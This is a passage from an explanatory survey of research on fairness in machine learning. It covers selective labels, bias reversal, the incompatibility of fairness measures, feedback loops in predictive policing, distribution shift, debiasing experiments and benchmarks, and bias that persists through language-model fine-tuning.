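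Enforcing fairness during training can make a model perform worse on the population it will serve. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) describe cases where this happens and the exact conditions under which enforcing fairness yields the best model.

### Records of people whom someone else selected

A bank has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. Such data have selective labels, meaning the outcome is known only for people an earlier decision-maker picked. The sample can be skewed even if every label is accurate.

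Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that a model adjusted to be fair on such records can remain unfair to the same group in the full population. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 creditworthy applicants. In group A, 80 have a high credit score and 20 a low one, and the bank approved them all. In group B, 40 have a high score and 60 a low one, and the bank approved all 40 but only ten of the 60. A new model approves everyone with a high score. On the bank's records, which include only approved applicants, its true positive rate is 80 per cent in both groups (80 of 100 and 40 of 50), so it satisfies equal opportunity. Among all creditworthy applicants, the rate is still 80 per cent in group A but only 40 per cent in group B, because the model would reject all 50 creditworthy people missing from group B's records.

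Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The bank took a chance on low-scoring applicants in one group but rarely on those in the other.

Their own loan example shows that this unfairness can arise even if the bank is not openly prejudiced. They simulate 100,000 applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group that has fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. The number of accounts predicts repayment slightly better in that group. The bank approves each applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, and a developer sees outcomes only for those approved. The developer then uses the method of Hardt and colleagues to set a cutoff for each group that equalises true positive rates among approved applicants. For every target rate between 58 and 95 per cent, the disadvantaged group has the lower true positive rate among all applicants.

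If the bank kept the applications it rejected, the developer can correct the estimate by working out each applicant's estimated chance of approval and weighting the approved ones by the inverse of that chance. In the small example, the ten approved low scorers in group B represent 60 low scorers, so each gets a weight of six. The estimated true positive rate becomes 40 / (40 + 60), or 40 per cent, which is correct, and the developer can now adjust the cutoff. Unlike the weights in Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, these weights depend on people's features.

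Underrepresentation alone does not cause the problem. Kallus and Zhou prove that if an applicant's chance of selection depends only on group membership, the true positive rates measured from the records are correct. If the bank had approved a random quarter of group B, its records would contain 10 creditworthy people with high scores and 15 with low ones, and the model's true positive rate would again be 40 per cent.

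They also tested the idea on New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme, in which police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in about 90 per cent of stops. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to wrongly target 11 per cent of the innocent people stopped in each ethnic group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by precinct and ethnicity. The estimated rate stayed at 11 per cent for white people but rose to 14 per cent for black people, 15 per cent for black Hispanics and 20 per cent for white Hispanics. The estimates assume that, within each precinct and ethnic group, the people stopped resemble everyone else on the remaining features. This assumption is strong because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion.

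An adjusted model can disadvantage an unexpected group. When Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes from a set of credit card records, the adjusted model disadvantaged younger people. It disadvantaged older people when they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependant.

### When biased selection favours the disadvantaged group

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They prove that the more biased an earlier decision-maker was against a group, the more a model trained on the resulting records can favour that group. They call this "bias reversal".

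In a hypothetical group, half the people carry contraband with probability 0.4 and the other half with probability 0.1. A police officer can tell the halves apart by their behaviour, but the records do not describe behaviour. An unbiased officer searches only the first half, so 40 per cent of searches find contraband, and a model trained on those searches predicts a risk of 0.4 for everyone in the group. A biased officer searches members of this group on weaker grounds and so searches them all, and a model trained on those searches predicts 0.25. If an automated system searches anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.3, it will search the whole group when the model is trained on the unbiased officer's searches and nobody when it is trained on the biased officer's.

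The biased officer's records happen to match the group's true average risk of 0.25. The unbiased officer judged risk well, so the safer half of the group is missing from that officer's data.

Reversal also happens when bias reduces the number of records. A hiring manager who is biased against a group hires only its most impressive candidates. These hires perform well, so a model trained on their records predicts that people from this group will make good employees. More bias makes the predictions less accurate, but the error favours the group.

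However, reversal depends on which label the model learns to predict. With the same group and the same two officers, other labels give very different results.

| What the model predicts | Unbiased officer | Biased officer |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people who were searched | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The officer's decision to search, using everyone | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Contraband found, counting unsearched people as innocent | 0.20 | 0.25 |

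With either of the last two labels, a more biased officer produces a higher predicted risk, so the model inherits the bias in the usual way. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring tools commonly train on the human decision, and that some medical applications treat missing outcomes as negative. Franglen's program at St George's imitated the selectors' decisions, so reversal could not have helped the applicants the program penalised.

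Biased labels can also cancel the effect. If the biased officer also planted contraband on a fifth of the innocent people in the group, the recorded rate would rise from 0.25 back to 0.4 (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2). If the law forbids the model to use race, the effect depends on how well the other features reveal race. Rambachan and Roth show that reversal still occurs if those features reveal race completely, but that the gap between groups can move in either direction if they reveal it only partly.

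Rambachan and Roth checked the theory on New York's stop-and-frisk records, treating the officers' stated reasons for a stop as information that the model could not see. They deleted some of the searches to create data sets with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias increased, a model predicting contraband among people searched placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of its predictions, while models using either of the other labels placed more there. Because the researchers created the bias themselves, the exercise illustrates the theory but doesn't show which effect dominates in real police data.

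The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about what information the earlier decision-maker used. Kallus and Zhou assume that selection depended only on recorded features and chance. A model can then learn the right risk for each kind of person, but the developer gets the true positive rates wrong by measuring them on an unrepresentative mix of people. Rambachan and Roth assume that the decision-maker also used unrecorded information, so the predicted risks themselves are wrong.

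Kallus and Zhou measure the gap between groups after a fairness adjustment, whereas Rambachan and Roth make no adjustment and compare the model with one trained on a less biased officer's records. A group can fare better under the model trained on the more biased officer's records and still be treated unfairly. A real loan officer probably relies on both the file and an impression from the interview, so both effects could occur at once. The records don't include that impression, so they alone can't show how large each effect is.

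### Why the measures conflict even with perfect records

Another limit applies even if every label is correct and nobody is missing from the data. It concerns positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly.

In a group of N people with base rate p, the model correctly flags p × N × TPR people, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate (FPR):

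FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, only the base-rate factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.7.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who should be flagged | 500 | 300 |
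| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who should not be flagged | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had correctly reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If PPVs and true positive rates were equal, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also rated a larger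 share of black reoffenders as high risk, which widened the gap.

Chouldechova also shows how such a gap can affect prison sentences. If a high-risk rating added ten months to a sentence, people in the table's example who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.7 months longer in the first group than in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability. They require calibration within each group. They also require the average score of people who have the outcome to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of people who do not. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so for each group

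p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If y is less than 1, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so the groups must have the same base rate. If y is 1, x must be 0, which means that the model predicts perfectly. No other case is possible. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting all three requirements approximately takes nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies equally to human judges who assign the scores.

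If base rates differ between groups, a model that flags some people correctly and others wrongly cannot have equal positive predictive values, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates all at once. It can still equalise any two. The proofs do not determine which two to choose, or show that the remaining gap must be large or that it amounts to unlawful discrimination.

Cleaning the training data cannot remove the conflict, because the equation applies to the people the system judges. Relabelling can equalise base rates in the records, but it doesn't change how many people in each group will repay a loan or commit a crime. If the measured base rates differ only because the labels are biased, however, the conflict may disappear once someone measures the true outcomes. Figures on reoffending, for instance, often count new arrests, so heavier policing of a group can raise its measured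 base rate. Blum and Stangl avoid the conflict by assuming equal true base rates.

### Data that the system creates for itself

A deployed system often influences the data its developer next trains it on. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simple model in which a police officer visits one of two districts each day. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

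Suppose a visit has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a crime in district A and an 11 per cent chance in district B. Ensign and colleagues want visits to be proportional to crime, so B should get about 52 per cent of them. Instead, B's share approaches 100 per cent, because the number of crimes the officer records depends on the number of visits as well as the crime rate. More records lead to more visits, which lead to more records, and nothing in the process corrects for this. This happens whatever mix of balls the urn contained at the start, so accurate initial data do not prevent it. If the two crime rates are exactly equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, instead of converging to an even split.

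Crimes reported by residents make the loop much weaker, because residents can report a crime whether or not the officer is there. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report accurately, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives district B 53.6 per cent of visits instead of the correct 52.4 per cent. The error grows with the difference between the districts' crime rates. If the rates are 10 and 20 per cent, the district with the higher rate gets 73 per cent of visits instead of 67. These figures are optimistic, because people report crime more readily in some areas than in others.

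Developers can correct for uneven policing by discarding some of the data. If police make 90 per cent of their visits to one district, the developer randomly discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other district. Multiplying each district's share of visits by the share of discovered crimes kept gives 0.9 × 0.1 for the first and 0.1 × 0.9 for the second, so the extra visits no longer skew the data. Ensign and colleagues tested this on simulated policing of drug crime in Oakland, California, comparing the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top district should have received 56.7 per cent of the police. The uncorrected urn model eventually sent all the police there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. The correction also helped PredPol, a commercial policing system, although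 its predictions remained noisy.

The developer must repeat the correction for every new batch of data and needs a record of where the police went. The method also assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much occurs, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. Banks and employers face a similar feedback loop, since they see outcomes only for the people they lend to or hire.

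### When the population changes

People's circumstances can change even if the system has no influence on them. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) examines what happens when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients who may have a disease. In each of two groups, 30 per cent of patients have it, the true positive rate is 70 per cent and the false positive rate is 20 per cent. The model therefore flags 35 per cent of each group, with a PPV of 60 per cent. The disease then spreads in one group until half its patients have it.

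If the disease still causes the same symptoms, the true and false positive rates stay the same, and the model still satisfies equalized odds. But it now flags 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 45 per cent, of the affected group, and the PPV there rises to 78 per cent. The unchanged model therefore no longer satisfies demographic parity or has equal PPVs across groups. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a change in base rates breaks demographic parity unless the model is useless or the changes in the two groups offset each other. Reweighing aims at demographic parity, so such a change can undo its effect.

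The result that equalized odds carries over requires people with the same label in the same group to have the same mix of features before and after the change. Selective labels can break that condition. In the bank example, the creditworthy members of group B in the records had much higher scores than creditworthy members of the group overall, so the true positive rate did not carry over.

Asiaee and Aryan propose that developers who need demographic parity estimate the new base rates from recent cases, which do not need labels, and then reset each group's threshold. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how unfair a model could become if the new population differs from the old one by no more than a given amount. This can help a developer avoid a risky deployment, but someone has to decide how large a difference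 to allow for.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a fair model as one whose predictions remain stable when the composition of the protected groups changes. Its guarantees hold across a range of demographic compositions, so the developer does not need to know in advance which one will apply after deployment. Other kinds of change, such as a recession that makes missed payments a weaker sign of future default, would need a separate argument.

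## Experiments with predictive models

Mathematicians have to assume how biased data came about, but experimenters can corrupt real records in a way they choose. They can then train one model on the original records and another on the corrupted ones. If nothing else differs between the two models' training, the corruption must have caused any consistent difference in their decisions.

### Deliberately damaged training data

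Ceccon and colleagues did this with seven public data sets. Five are tables: American census records for predicting income (Adult) and employment (Folktables), criminal records (Compas), statistics on American communities (Crime) and German loan applications (German). The other two contain chest X-rays (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). The researchers used Adult twice, once to compare men with women and once to compare married with unmarried people, which makes eight comparisons.

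In each comparison, the researchers introduced bias into the records of the historically disadvantaged group. To create underrepresentation, they removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the group's records. To create label bias, they changed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the group's favourable labels, such as "good credit risk", to unfavourable ones. They then trained ordinary models, with no fairness method and no access to the protected characteristic, and tested them on unaltered records. They repeated each training run ten times and averaged the results.

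The table gives the equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The last column gives proxy strength on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Comparison | Undamaged | Group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
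| Compas, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the disadvantaged group entirely rarely changed the gap much, presumably because the features usually predict the outcome in much the same way in both groups. The clearest exception is sex in Adult, where the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Removing 80 per cent of the women left it at 0.09, so a fifth of their records was apparently enough to keep the gap small. One would not expect removing a whole group to matter so little from Suresh and Guttag's example of the smile detector. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to use the result to justify leaving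 people out. They suggest using scarce, high-quality records of a small group mainly to test models, since adding them to the training data often changes little.

Label bias did far more harm than leaving women out of the training data. In the Adult dataset, changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels to unfavourable widened the gap as much as removing every woman did, and changing all of them raised it to 0.55. On the chest X-rays, a model trained with all the women's positive labels changed to negative detected 3 per cent of the conditions in women and 52 per cent of those in men.

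Unlike the gaps in the other datasets, the gap in Compas barely moved, but the true positive rates behind it fell sharply. When the researchers flipped every favourable label ("did not reoffend") for African-American defendants, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model classified correctly fell from 68 to 7 per cent among African-Americans and from 85 to 22 per cent among white defendants. With another type of model, both shares fell to zero, so the model satisfied equal opportunity while wrongly predicting that every non-reoffender would reoffend.

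Proxies help to explain why the damage spread to white defendants. The features in Compas and Folktables reveal ethnicity only weakly, so the model cannot easily separate the group with unreliable labels from the other, and it lowers its predictions for similar people in both. In Adult and NIH the features nearly identify the group, and the model lowers its predictions for that group alone. The data sets also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Ceccon and colleagues therefore removed the most revealing features from Adult and Folktables one at a time. As the proxies became weaker, flipping labels widened the gap less. This is better evidence that strong proxies make label bias worse, although the Compas result suggests that without strong proxies some of the harm may move to the other group instead of disappearing.

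The paper claims that if a group's labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence for this is weak. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the gap by between 0.01 and 0.13 in six of the eight comparisons and widened it slightly in the other two, Compas and NIH. The change was clearly larger than its standard deviation only for marital status in Adult (0.13 against 0.06). Leaving out unmarried people narrowed that gap even with the original labels, from 0.36 to 0.29, so label bias is only part of the explanation. The widening in Compas and NIH is also uncertain, because the separately reported gaps in the table above imply a slight narrowing in both. A safer conclusion is that adding records of a group helps less, or not at all, when the labels are biased against it.

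Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", which they define in a footnote as random samples of the original data. The labels in the original data may themselves be biased. Figures on reoffending depend partly on where the police look for crime, and the NIH labels come from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The data behind the "undamaged" column therefore have an unknown amount of bias, and the experiment measures the effect of adding more. This shows that label bias causes unequal error rates, but not how much label bias a real data set contains.

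Developers rarely have clean labels to test against, so Ceccon and colleagues also tried to detect label bias without them. They measured whether a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well for the disadvantaged group. Their score rose as they flipped more labels, except on the Compas dataset, where it barely changed. They concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased records from accurate records of groups that really differ.

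### Engineers with good and bad data

In these experiments the same code ran on every version of the data. In practice, engineers look at their data and make choices about it, and they may work differently when it is bad. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Biased Programmers?* by randomly assigning different data to about 400 machine learning engineers. Around 80 per cent were taking an intensive university course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers hired online.

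Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the biographical facts on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. Together, the programs made 8.2 million predictions. The correct answers came from an international survey in which adults took a standardised test, so they did not depend on an employer's opinion. The researchers also had the programs score pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex, much as Collier did at St George's.

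The engineers worked under four conditions:

| Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|
| Representative sample | None |
| Skewed sample | None |
| Skewed sample | A reminder that the data might be biased |
| Skewed sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) built the skewed sample to be biased against women. They describe it in a public registration of the trial as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.

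The training data was the main cause of biased predictions. Engineers with the representative sample produced less biased programs, and because the data was assigned at random, differences in talent or attitude probably don't explain this. About a third of the improvement came from the engineers' effort. Those with better data worked more hours and responded more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more. An experiment that runs fixed code on good and bad data would not measure this part of the benefit.

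Cowgill and colleagues found little support for the popular alternative explanation that biased programmers write biased programs. They saw no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. A diverse team could still help, because two men tended to make similar prediction errors. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more of the errors than averaging two men's did.

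Giving engineers good data worked better than telling them how to repair bad data. Those who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. A company that relies on its developers to correct a skewed sample might see similar results, even if the correction method is sound.

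This experiment is compatible with the finding that removing a group's records hardly matters, because Ceccon and colleagues removed records without regard to the group members' abilities, whereas Cowgill and colleagues used a sample chosen to fit a stereotype. Kallus and Zhou's work on selective labels points to the same distinction.

The survey supplied good labels, and the bias came from which people were included in the data. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when an employer's performance ratings are themselves prejudiced. No one used the predictions to hire or reject applicants, so the experiment also cannot show what managers would have done with them. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to this setting.

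### Comparisons of debiasing methods

Other researchers take existing data sets, apply several debiasing methods and compare the results. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled 44 data sets with one or more protected characteristics each, giving 136 combinations. For each combination they trained an ordinary model and seven debiased ones on each of five random divisions of the data, for a total of 5,440 models.

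Two of the seven methods, Feldman and colleagues' feature repair and Learning Fair Representations, change the data. The second replaces the original features with new ones meant to hide group membership but keep the information needed for prediction. Four methods change the training process, and one sets separate thresholds for each group after training. The seven do not include reweighing, the most familiar data-level method, so the results provide little direct evidence about it.

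Many of the interventions had almost no effect, changing the scores by no more than 0.01. When they made a meaningful difference, fairness often improved but accuracy fell. No method was consistently best. Learning Fair Representations tended to rank well, but on some data sets it failed to produce a usable model. Developers therefore have little assurance that the method with the best published average will work on their own data.

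Simson and colleagues then looked for properties of the data that predict whether a method will work. The strength of the proxies mattered for every method, though less for one that changes the training process. This agrees with the experiments on injected label bias, but the two studies are not entirely independent because Alessandro Fabris worked on both.

They also criticise researchers for testing on the same few data sets, especially Adult, Compas and German. Some of these have noisy records, coding mistakes or artificial prediction tasks. The criticism applies to much of the evidence, including the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, who used all three. The larger collection only partly solves the problem, because nearly 60 per cent of its data sets come from the United States.

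There is less evidence comparing data-level methods specifically. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) note that these methods have received less attention than the alternatives and lack standard evaluation tools, which the paper sets out to provide. In the most encouraging comparison, Yang and colleagues tested 13 methods for image classification and recommended data-level methods as the most effective, according to *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025).

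*FairSelect* (2026) tested interventions on synthetic and real clinical data and found that combining methods generally produced larger average improvements than using one alone. This makes sense if a data set has several faults. The effects depended heavily on context, so a combination needs as much testing as a single method.

### Who gains when a gap narrows

A gap can shrink because the disadvantaged group does better, the other group does worse, or both. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation of computer vision models in which debiasing methods improved fairness by making performance worse for every group. A benchmark that reports only the gap would count this as a success.

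*Reweighting is not Harmless* examines the same problem for reweighing. Its simulations use accurate labels, so the researchers know who has a medical condition and whom the model misses. In one simulation, a minority makes up 20 per cent of the population, and the condition affects 13.5 per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the majority. Before reweighing, the share of cases the model missed was 10.3 percentage points higher in the majority than in the minority. Reweighing cut this difference to 2.1 points.

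However, about three quarters of that improvement came from the model missing more cases in the minority group. The share it missed rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so that measure did not reveal the increase. The pattern appeared with all six types of model the researchers tried, averaged over 3,000 simulated data sets.

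Reweighing affects the minority more because of how the weights are calculated. In a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, that includes group membership as a feature, reweighing shifts each group's predicted odds towards the odds for the whole population. Here the overall rate is 0.2 × 13.5 + 0.8 × 10, or 10.7 per cent, which is close to the majority's rate because the majority makes up 80 per cent of the population. The minority's predicted odds therefore fall by about 23 per cent, while the majority's rise by about 8 per cent.

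When the minority had the lower rate of the condition, at 7 per cent, the share of minority cases that the model missed fell by 11.2 percentage points after reweighing. Reweighing can therefore make a model miss fewer or more patients in a small group, depending on which group has the higher recorded rate.

The effect of reweighing also depends on whether the records are accurate. *Reweighting is not Harmless* gives the example of postpartum depression in the United States, where doctors screen women from ethnic minorities less often. If the records miss many of these women's cases, a minority with a high true rate may appear to have a low one, and reweighing may partly correct the error. If the records are accurate and the rate really is higher, reweighing will cause the model to overlook women who need treatment. Someone has to investigate the screening to find out which is true.

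### Whether the gains carry over to new data

A debiased model may look fair on one set of test records and unfair on another. Agrawal and colleagues studied this using nine data sets and three debiasing methods: reweighing, adjusting outputs to aim for equalized odds, and a more flexible output adjustment that they developed. They split each data set into training and test records in 100 different ways and applied every method to each split, so only the choice of records varied for a given data set and method.

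The results varied widely. On four of the nine data sets, no method reached full fairness by the measure chosen for that data set. In nearly all the experiments, the debiased model was less fair than the original for some divisions of the data. A method could also succeed with one set of test records and have no effect with another, so a company that tests its model only once could easily get a lucky result.

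Chance affects fairness scores more when a group is small. Suppose a test set contains 40 qualified women and 4,000 qualified men. If the model happens to recognise four more women, their true positive rate rises by ten percentage points, whereas four more men would raise the men's rate by only a tenth of a point. Agrawal and colleagues prove that one component of the uncertainty is inversely proportional to each group's share of the data. In their simulations, fairness scores also became less stable as a group became rarer. A fairness test may therefore be least reliable for the groups that most need protection.

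A worse fairness score does not always mean that a method failed at its own task. Standard reweighing aims at demographic parity, which none of the nine experiments measured. They used measures such as the false positive rate, which reweighing might worsen even as groups' selection rates become more similar. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a later experiment, where an adjustment for equalized odds worsened a different measure. However, the mismatch cannot explain why results varied so much between divisions of the same data.

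They also tried milder versions of each method. With reweighing at half strength, for example, a weight of 2 becomes 1.5. In 12 of the 27 combinations of data set and method, partial debiasing made the model fairer on new records than full debiasing did. The full correction had apparently fitted chance patterns in the training data as well as the real difference between groups.

Unstable results also make abuse possible. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), warn that a company could train many models, keep the one that looks fairest on a particular test and present it as non-discriminatory. They named this practice after "p-hacking", in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until they get a statistically significant result. A careful developer can also d-hack unintentionally by trusting the best score.

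To demonstrate the risk, they trained four types of model on mortgage records from Boston, using a common toolkit to reduce the difference between the selection rates of men and women. Logistic regression was the least fair on average over ten random divisions of the data, with a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But in its best division, the difference was under 7 points, and it was the fairest of the four.

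Black and colleagues then tested models on people from a different place than those in the training data. They trained one set of models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested it in a more rural part of the region. They trained another set to predict income from Californian census records and tested it in Tennessee. The table gives the differences in selection rates in percentage points.

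| Type of model | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

The difference in selection rates grew in all eight cases, and the fairest model in the original place was not the fairest in the new one in either experiment. Accuracy did not indicate fairness either. In the rural area, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 82 to 92 per cent, while its difference in selection rates more than tripled.

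These models were trained with fairness constraints rather than on cleaned data, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about removing bias from data. But cleaning the training records would not change Tennessee's population, and Asiaee and Aryan proved that changing base rates can break demographic parity regardless of the method that produced it. The table also has no figures for models trained without a fairness method, so it doesn't show whether the debiased models were still better than those. Black and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues in which training a model in one American state and testing it in another could make it more or less fair.

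The practical response is to test a model repeatedly and on the people it will be used to assess. Black and colleagues recommend that developers choose their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run, including those with unwelcome results. They also want developers to make it easy for each organisation using a model to check the model's fairness on the organisation's own data.

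## Experiments with language models

A firm that screens CVs with a language model usually cannot inspect the data the model learned from, as the engineers in those experiments could. A language model learns which words tend to occur together from an enormous amount of text, and can then answer questions and follow written instructions. The firm did not choose that text, which may contain no record of anyone the firm hired or rejected.

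During pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict missing or next words in text that comes largely from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and give answers people prefer, a stage often called post-training. A customer might also use it to teach the model one task, such as sorting CVs by occupation. Whoever uses the model then writes a prompt, which contains the instructions and documents the model should work from. The prompt affects the answer but doesn't change the model.

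Only the developer can clean the pretraining text. Customers who fine-tune the model can clean their fine-tuning data, but those who only write prompts have no training data to clean. How much customers can do about bias therefore depends on whether the bias from pretraining persists through the later stages.

### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a developer could reduce a model's bias once and benefit everyone who later adapts it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, to detect hate speech in one collection of posts, and penalised it for relying on words such as "Muslim" or "black". Then they fine-tuned it again on a different collection without the penalty. They measured the remaining bias with 77,000 artificial sentences that mention various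 groups, adding up how far the false positive rate for each group's name differed from the overall rate, so a lower score means less bias.

| Training | Final task: posts from Gab | Final task: posts from Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only, no penalty | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other collection first, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other collection first, with penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with penalty | 4.2 | 3.8 |

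Part of the benefit carried over. But most of the improvement also appeared when the earlier training had no penalty, so much of it probably came from the extra training. Applying the penalty during the final task worked far better. In a separate test of whether a model wrongly flags harmless tweets in African American English, reducing bias during the earlier training helped slightly, but reducing it during the final task didn't help. In a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, the model given the earlier training was more biased than one trained only on the final task.

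Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to predict people's occupations from online biographies. In some versions they removed gender associations from its internal representations of words, and in others they added random noise or skipped pretraining. The bias after fine-tuning hardly changed. The model correctly identified surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she", however strongly they had debiased it beforehand.

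The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jin and colleagues reduced bias through extra training on a related task, while Steed and colleagues edited the model directly. Steed and colleagues consider the earlier results compatible with their own, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned before.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this work at the American bank Wells Fargo with BERT, another early model, which has about 110 million parameters. They used the same collection of over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. The pronouns had been removed, but the researchers knew which ones each biography had originally contained. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for "she" biographies by the rate for "he" biographies, so a ratio of 1 means the model correctly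 identifies the occupation equally often for both.

As in the earlier study, changing BERT before fine-tuning made little difference. The share of "she" biographies in an occupation predicted the ratio better than BERT's own associations between pronouns and occupations did. Steed and colleagues found that, for RoBERTa, a 10 per cent increase in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5 per cent increase in the ratio. Their debiasing reduced the model's association between "she" and nurses, but a reduction of that size in the association between "she" and an occupation went with a change of only 0.5 per cent in the ratio.

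To balance the biographies, Baksi and colleagues discarded "he" biographies in occupations where men were the majority and "she" biographies where women were, but the ratios stayed almost exactly the same. Balancing changes the number of women in the data but not how people write about them. A biography might still mention motherhood or a women's college, and the model can learn from such words.

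The researchers searched BERT's vocabulary for words whose internal representations were close to those of "he" and "she", kept the 75 closest that occurred often in the biographies, and checked by hand that they were related to gender. After they deleted these words from the fine-tuning data, the ratios moved close to 1, and the bias of the ordinary pretrained model fell in every occupation. They got similar results by scoring each word for how strongly it suggests a woman and deleting the highest-scoring words. The average of these scores over a whole biography identified the person's gender with 96 per cent accuracy, even without the original pronouns. This is good evidence that cleaning fine-tuning data can reduce bias if the developer removes the words that act as proxies for gender instead of only balancing the groups.

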